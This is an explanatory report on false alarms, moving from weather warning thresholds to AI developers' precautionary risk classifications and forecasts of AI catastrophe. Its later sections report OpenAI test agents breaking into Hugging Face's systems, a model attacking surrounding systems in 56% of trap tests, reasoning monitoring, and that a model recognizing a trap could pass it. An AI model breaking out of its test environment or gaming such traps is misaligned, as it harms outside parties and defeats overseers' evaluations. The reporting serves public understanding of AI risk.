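If everyone in the worked example responds, a warning threshold of 5% saves the public 745 compared with no warnings, and a threshold of 20% saves 473. These savings are proportional to the share of people who respond, since people who ignore a warning neither pay for protection nor benefit from it. A forecaster should therefore warn less often only if the extra false alarms reduce response so much that the 5% threshold saves less than the 20% threshold.

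The 20% threshold is therefore better only if the extra false alarms at 5% reduce the response by more than about 36.5%, since 473/745 is about 63.5%. A threshold of 10% saves 662, so it is better than 5% if the extra false alarms reduce the response by more than about 11%. A modest cry-wolf effect can justify raising the threshold from 5% to 10%, but raising it to 20% requires a large one.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added the effect of false alarms on people's response to the cost-loss rule. In their model, the share of people who respond is the warning threshold raised to a power λ, which measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always responds. If λ is 1, 5% respond when the threshold is 5%, and half respond when it is 50%.

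Roulston and Smith first consider a case where every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, λ is 1 and protection costs almost nothing. If forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t, their warnings cover a share 1 − t² of all losses, and a share t of people respond. The best threshold maximizes t × (1 − t²), which gives 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would put it near zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and that people's imperfect response to warnings might justify it.

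Their formula can also be applied to the worked example, with λ at 0.2 for mild intolerance and 1 for strong intolerance:

| Warning threshold | Share of warnings that are false | Saving if everyone responds | Saving with mild intolerance | Saving with strong intolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | **745** | 409 | 37 |
| 10% | 77% | 662 | **418** | 66 |
| 20% | 63% | 473 | 343 | **95** |
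| 50% | 33% | 180 | 157 | 90 |

When people are mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold from 5% to 10% hardly changes the saving. When they are strongly intolerant, the best threshold is much higher, but no threshold saves much more than 100. Roulston and Smith likewise found that when events are rare and people are very intolerant, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. They found the greatest gain when people are mildly intolerant and events are fairly common. In one such case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold to about 30% cuts the cost by more than half.

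Roulston and Smith chose their formula for convenience and admit that the real relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood. The tornado surveys give a rough idea of how strong it is. In the worked example, lowering the warning threshold from 20% to 5% raises the false alarm ratio by 23 percentage points. If two thirds of people responded at the 20% threshold, Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action would lower that to about 56%, a relative fall of 16%, so the 5% threshold would still be better. Their estimate for sheltering would lower it to about 39%, a relative fall of 41%, which is just enough to make the 20% threshold better. If Lim and colleagues are right, response would fall little or not at all, and the forecaster should stay at 5%.

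A stricter threshold also causes more missed events, which can damage trust too. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. They spent less when forecasts often gave false alarms than when forecasts were more accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, they spent more, with or without a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety. A forecaster who raises her threshold to protect her credibility may therefore lead people to take precautions she says they don't need.

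Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that false alarms and warning lead times had about equally large effects on tornado casualties, so the National Weather Service couldn't have saved lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Simmons sounded more favourable to a stricter threshold in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, where he said there was merit in reducing false alarms.

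### Do probabilities keep people listening?

If forecasters stated the probability, the newcomer would know how many false alarms to expect and the shopkeeper could apply his own threshold. They also wouldn't have to guess how tolerant people are of false alarms, which is why Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters who can't justify such guesses publish only probabilities.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested how people respond to false alarms by asking 354 psychology students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students got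 advice from a computer. In one version, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%).

Students who got the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The effect was moderate, but LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. If both groups faced the same nights, the extra advice consisted of 11 recommendations, 2 of them correct, so following it all would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000, a net loss of only $1,000.

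Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Lim and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, report that lowering the false alarm ratio had no significant effect on compliance. The experiment is good evidence that probabilities can help, but the students were playing for prize money and had time to think, and people who hear a siren at night may not stop to compare probabilities.

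In another experiment, reported in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared probabilities with plain recommendations. The plain recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, and giving people both achieved most of the possible gains. Recommendations help people who find probabilities hard to use, and there may be many of them. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, observes that probabilities improve weather decisions on average, but that it is unclear whether everyone can use them to advantage.

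Graded warnings are a simpler alternative that uses a few levels instead of a percentage. Wickens and Colcombe gave some of their pilots an extra middle level for aircraft that might or might not come too close. It had no overall benefit over an on-off alert. In their first experiment, with only 12 pilots, those with the extra level responded faster when the flying task was easy but slower when it was hard. Grades help only if they distinguish one danger from another, which the Texas weather office's flash flood labels did not.

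Explaining a false alarm afterwards may also protect trust. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false, and that explanations can make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms. If the newcomer were told that the storm was rotating but never produced a tornado, they would have evidence that there was a real reason to sound the siren.

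Warnings that give a probability don't work if people treat the probability as a prediction that the event will happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story from an online forum, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist whose probabilities are wrong.

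## Precautionary risk classifications by AI developers

When an AI company warns that one of its models may be dangerous, it usually gives no probability. It says that it cannot rule the danger out, and it adds safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this since May 2025, in most cases without knowing whether the model had the dangerous ability.

### How developers sort their models

Developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon. They compare the results with "capability thresholds", which describe what a dangerous model could do. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

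Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Before May 2025, all its models had the basic set, ASL-2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Its purpose is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

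| Level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Guard against persistent misuse and against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tighten security, and add strong safeguards against misuse before release |
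| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

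A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability. The developer's warning threshold is how likely a model must be to have that ability before the developer adds safeguards. A classification is a false alarm if the model turns out to lack the ability, not merely because no attack follows.

### Safeguards unless danger is ruled out

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Under such a rule, a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has to treat it as if it were.

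Weak tests therefore produce more alarms. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 100. A harmless model has a true score of 80 and a dangerous one 120, but every test has some random error. Under Anthropic's kind of rule, the developer adds safeguards unless the result is so low that a model at the threshold would score that low or lower only 5% of the time. Under the opposite rule, it adds safeguards only if the result is so high that a model at the threshold would score that high or higher only 5% of the time.

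| Standard deviation of the test's error | Harmless models that get safeguards when the developer must rule danger out | Dangerous models that escape safeguards when the developer must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1% | 1% |
| 10 points | 36% | 36% |
| 20 points | 74% | 74% |

Each rule makes the other kind of mistake less than 1% of the time. The harmless model is the same in every row, so the extra alarms come entirely from the poorer test.

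An AI developer that gives a model a precautionary risk classification because it can't rule out danger isn't necessarily exaggerating, since it may be describing its own ignorance accurately. But "can't rule out", like an intelligence analyst's "quite possible", is too vague to score for accuracy, and readers may take it as a stronger warning than the developer meant.

Requiring developers to rule out danger gives them a reason to test well, because careless testing will lead to more alarms. If an alarm instead required proof of danger, they could avoid alarms by testing carelessly.

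The extra alarms are worthwhile if the safeguards cost society less than the harm they prevent on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster costing $200 billion, and safeguards would remove half of that added risk. The safeguards would then prevent an average loss of $10 million a year (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 billion). If the added risk were 1 in 100,000, the figure would fall to $100,000. These numbers are invented, and the announcements that follow contain no estimates that could replace them.

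### The biological alarms of 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it did so partly because Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and because some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary. It said it might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold for requiring them.

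The alarm was at least selective. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a related model, had improved too little to come near the threshold.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of "classifiers", AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic called some false positives inevitable but expected them to affect little of its traffic. Vetted users could apply for exemptions. A false alarm about Opus 4 would therefore mean some extra computing, a good deal of security work and blocked questions for a few biologists. These burdens seem modest compared with the harm the precautions were meant to prevent.

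In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
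- On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it beat the other models but fell short of the 42% that the median scientist with a doctorate scored.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

Experts who spent several hours with the system thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. They also found that it got details wrong in ways that could delay that work by months, and that beginners would still need practical skills.

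OpenAI argued that its previous models had already come close to the High level, and that although each improvement since then had looked minor, enough of them would push a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to wait for a large jump between models before applying the label. But it doesn't establish where the threshold is, and the same argument would justify the label for almost any successor.

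The label did become routine. OpenAI used nearly the same words about GPT-5, and by August 2026 it was treating new versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. As with the Texas weather office's flood labels, people can't use a label that every new model receives to decide which ones to worry about most. But the label still serves its main purpose, which is to switch on safeguards.

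### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. It began planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" before any of its models clearly did. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area, again as a precaution.

A more serious alarm followed on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions.

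Acting on the alarm delayed training and took computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The warning about Astra was only part of the reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own test agents.

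On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

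This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for the biological alarms. But the definition requires attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems and the published examples cover only a few, so outsiders have to take the rest of the judgement on trust.

The release went ahead despite the Critical rating because OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that it had. It decided to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An uncertain alarm about a model can therefore lead to safeguards that raise many small false alarms about its users.

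### Which alarms can outsiders check?

Astra's case went from "cannot rule out" to a firm claim in 25 days. Other experts could test much of that claim, because the existence of a software flaw can be checked and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers. However, the firm claim is still OpenAI's own, and one confirmed warning is little evidence of how often such warnings are right.

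Biological alarms are much harder to check. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers give them safer tasks that need similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have access only to the internet.

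The participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers and included Claude Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had raised the alarm about. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial's result is very weak evidence that AI is useless to a would-be bioterrorist, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

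They then combined the results from all the tasks to have more data. By this estimate, AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The people with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. However, the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

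The interval includes both no effect, which critics of the alarm expected, and the ratio of 2.25 that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted (success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it). The trial is evidence against very large effects on a typical task, at least for beginners using the models of that summer.

A more precise trial would not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic's threshold is "significant" help, which nobody has quantified. If a novice's chance of making a weapon rose from 1% to 1.4%, people would disagree about whether the increase was significant. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but a determined attacker might use AI more skilfully than a student with four hours of training.

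By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy but writes in a personal capacity, confirms in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence either way nine months after the Opus 4 alarm. That alarm, raised in May 2025, has therefore not been confirmed as either a hit or a false alarm, and people will have less reason to find out as the models go out of use.

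### A danger in the developer's own tests

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in its 2025 framework, which mentions models that could get around the isolation and monitoring meant to contain them. Yet OpenAI acknowledged after the break-in that it had not monitored all the training and testing in which models could use tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and seems to have underestimated the risk of the rest.

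The break-in is good evidence that a developer can warn too readily about one danger and prepare too little for another. The biological alarms concerned what outsiders might do with a released model, while this harm came from unreleased work inside the company. One event isn't enough to calculate a hit rate, but it counts against the view that developers err only towards alarm.

OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to build traps that tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognized the trap would produce the same result.

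### What a developer gains and loses by an alarm

What a developer stands to gain or lose can shift its warning threshold, as blame shifts a forecaster's. Some of these motives are documented, and others are guesses about what a company in this position would want.

If a developer ignored warning signs about a model that was later used in an attack, it could expect lawsuits and public fury, so it has a strong reason to add safeguards early. This motive is inferred, since none of the documents on these classifications gives liability as a reason. The closest statement on record is a moral one from an OpenAI employee, quoted in Fortune (2025), who said that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

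Precaution can also earn praise. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for choosing the High level "even without definitive evidence of risk". This doesn't show that OpenAI was seeking praise.

A more cynical explanation is that alarming claims are advertisements, since a model that might help to build a weapon must be powerful. This is also an inference, and it fits some cases better than others. A company trying to impress customers would hardly keep saying that it had no definitive evidence, as OpenAI did in 2025. The Astra announcement describes impressive feats, which could attract companies that want to find their own security flaws. But OpenAI also reported delays, restricted access and likely interruptions to its customers' work, all of which are bad for sales.

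The pressure against raising an alarm is better documented. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the abilities at the next levels. Those levels would have required protection against theft by foreign governments, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account of the pressure supported his argument for changing the policy, but it was also an awkward admission about his own employer.

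These incentives would make developers slower to raise an alarm the more a false one would hurt them. A company that adds cheap safeguards when the probability of danger is 5% might wait for 50% if a false alarm would stop its next model and harm it as much as a miss. The record fits this fairly well. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 while uncertain whether it was needed and later called the expense reasonable. OpenAI did declare the Critical level for Astra, but its framework let it release the model once it judged the safeguards adequate.

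### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the most burdensome consequence of an alarm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards in time. The new version presents the capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic instead promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals.

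Competition was one of the stated reasons. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that no company could build by itself, and the zone of ambiguity. A critic may suspect that revenue mattered more than any of these, but that is an inference.

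Karnofsky argues that the change will make it easier for Anthropic to be honest about danger, because admitting it no longer forces the company to stop. A false alarm would also harm the company less than before, so it should be willing to warn at a lower probability. But Anthropic can now report a high risk and carry on. Karnofsky acknowledges the worry that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but replies that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety.

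He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. As long as the evidence can't show whether the risk is low or high, he expects a company that stopped alone to "mostly be seen as crying wolf". OpenAI's two-week pause six months later doesn't test this prediction, because it was short and came after a real break-in.

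## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the charge of false alarm

AI developers rarely say how likely they think a disaster is, but forecasters do, and some of their figures are high enough that critics accuse the whole field of raising false alarms. The charge is hard to settle because most of the forecasts concern events years or decades away, and the best-known earlier warnings gave no figures.

### What the experts estimate

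In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked its standing panel about AI disasters. The panel consists of experts, superforecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments, and members of the public. The full panel includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

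The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Such an event could be no deadlier than a bus crash. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Experts also considered a far worse event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the first, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the second, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

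| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who quotes the 10% without its condition is overstating the forecast.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures for less extreme harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Assuming nobody took new precautions, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages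 were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic precautions, the average was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

"Catastrophic" outcomes here include more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and harms that nobody can count, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

The two groups of experts seem to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives a roughly 15% chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21%.

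Differences in method could explain much of this. The Delphi experts could count gradual and intangible harms, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so some questions had as few as 34 respondents. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can raise sharply, while the Institute reports medians. In a 2023 survey, for example, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

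In their paper, Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The public version is less careful. A headline in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", though the sentence below it attributes this to expert judgment. The same page says that such a probability would be "intolerable" under most risk-management frameworks. That conclusion holds only if the 10% is roughly right, and the experts' sincere belief in the figure does not establish that.

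### Why these numbers can hardly be scored

There were thousands of tornado warnings to check. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

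Many of the forecasts are also conditional. The Delphi figures that assume no new precautions can't be tested if governments take some before 2030. The Institute's two sets of estimates assume slow and rapid progress respectively, so at most one set will apply, and neither will if progress falls somewhere in between.

The Delphi figures will be partly testable if no new precautions are introduced. The expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the individual probabilities, even when the risks are linked. The panel put 18 risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, which implies catastrophes in at least two of the 24 areas, on average, by September 2030. But one disaster might count in several areas, and if the risks are closely linked, the most likely number could still be zero. Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring that the panel thinks at least one catastrophe is probable, because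 they didn't ask the panel that question. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's figures, but not conclusive evidence.

### Are the forecasts too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They say that a government must explain why it is restricting people's freedom, and that a probability does not count as an explanation unless the forecaster can show where it came from.

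People estimate most probabilities from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

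A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how their frequency falls with energy, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few of them changed their minds.

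Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough to justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare dangers, because ordinary scores can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

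That is too strong, because an auditor doesn't have to rely on the overall score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to 300 events that are really one-in-a-million chances. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. An auditor who checked only her 1% forecasts would therefore detect the exaggeration with hundreds of cases instead of millions. But 300 forecasts about elections and border disputes would be little evidence of how well she judges AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for AI extinction, which lacks similar cases to check.

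They also suggest that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But the rule rewards her for reporting the average of her range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she should say about 5%. This is also the right figure to use in the cost-loss rule, even though it may look inflated.

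One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody knows the odds of catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse, as the two also claim. A government that refuses to estimate the odds still acts on an implied estimate. If a restriction would cost 1 unit and reliably prevent a loss of 100, a government that rejects it to save money is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%.

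Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. They still favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is a reasonable way to choose precautions that impose little burden, but it rules out burdensome ones in advance, since hardly anyone would halt AI development to avert a negligible risk. The main disagreement is therefore about who should bear the consequences of not knowing how large the risk is, and better forecasting might not resolve it.

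### What the earlier warnings said

People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often begin with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI supposedly called too dangerous to release. OpenAI didn't use that phrase in its February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*. It wrote that it was holding back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. It gave no probability, called its decision an experiment, and said it was "not sure" the decision was right.

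The next day, the AI research and teaching group fast.ai also expressed doubt in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know the right answer.

OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, and by August it had some evidence for its concern. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first selected suitable GPT-2 samples. At least five other groups had already built their own versions of the model. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat (OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

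The warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The delay in releasing the full model can't explain much of the lack of misuse, since anyone could use it after November. But the false alarm did little harm, because it held up other people's work for only nine months. The warning was more accurate about where the technology was heading. Saeri and colleagues list deepfake fraud among the AI harms that people now suffer daily.

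The other common example is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wrote of profound risks to society and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed. But the signatories gave no probability or date, and they didn't claim that the next model would cause a disaster. The same is true of a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which prominent AI scientists said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

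Nobody can fairly call the signatories' warnings failed predictions, but the signatories can't claim success whatever happens next, because they never said what would count as being wrong. A call for an immediate pause suggests to most readers that the danger is close, even if the signatories meant only that it was possible.

Some proposals from the same period set a threshold that now looks too low. In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, a class that it thought could threaten human existence if the models' goals went badly wrong. Meta had already published Llama 2, which was above that threshold and has caused no such disaster. Critics have this sort of false alarm in mind, although the proposal was a precaution and not a forecast.

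### Do past false alarms discredit the next one?

Defenders of the AI safety movement have answered the charge partly by asking for examples. A writer sympathetic to the movement asked critics on social media for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The writer also reviewed older technological scares and found them poor comparisons. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but nobody credible thought that railways would end the world. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists explained why it wouldn't, whereas many AI experts are themselves worried about AI.

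Most of the people who saw the request already agreed with the writer, which weakened the search. A bigger problem is that vague warnings can't be proved wrong. If the movement's best-known statements contain no dates or probabilities, an empty list of failed predictions shows only that its members were careful or evasive. To the writer's credit, the essay offers a test. If AI capable of taking power from humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

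Another defence is that the false alarms don't matter. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, it can be worth answering 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. On this view, the fear of ever being wrong in public does more harm than the false alarms, and the remedy is to keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them.

The arithmetic again follows the cost-loss rule, and it is correct. But 99 false alarms are acceptable only if about one alarm in a hundred is real, and the dispute is about that rate. The acceptable number also depends on who makes the trips. A shepherd may think the flock is worth a hundred trips, while his neighbours, who own few of the sheep, think it is worth ten. Most proposals to restrict AI would also be much more burdensome than a walk up a hill.

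In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and then 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that a dose might be dangerous is not a failed prediction when the dose turns out to be safe.

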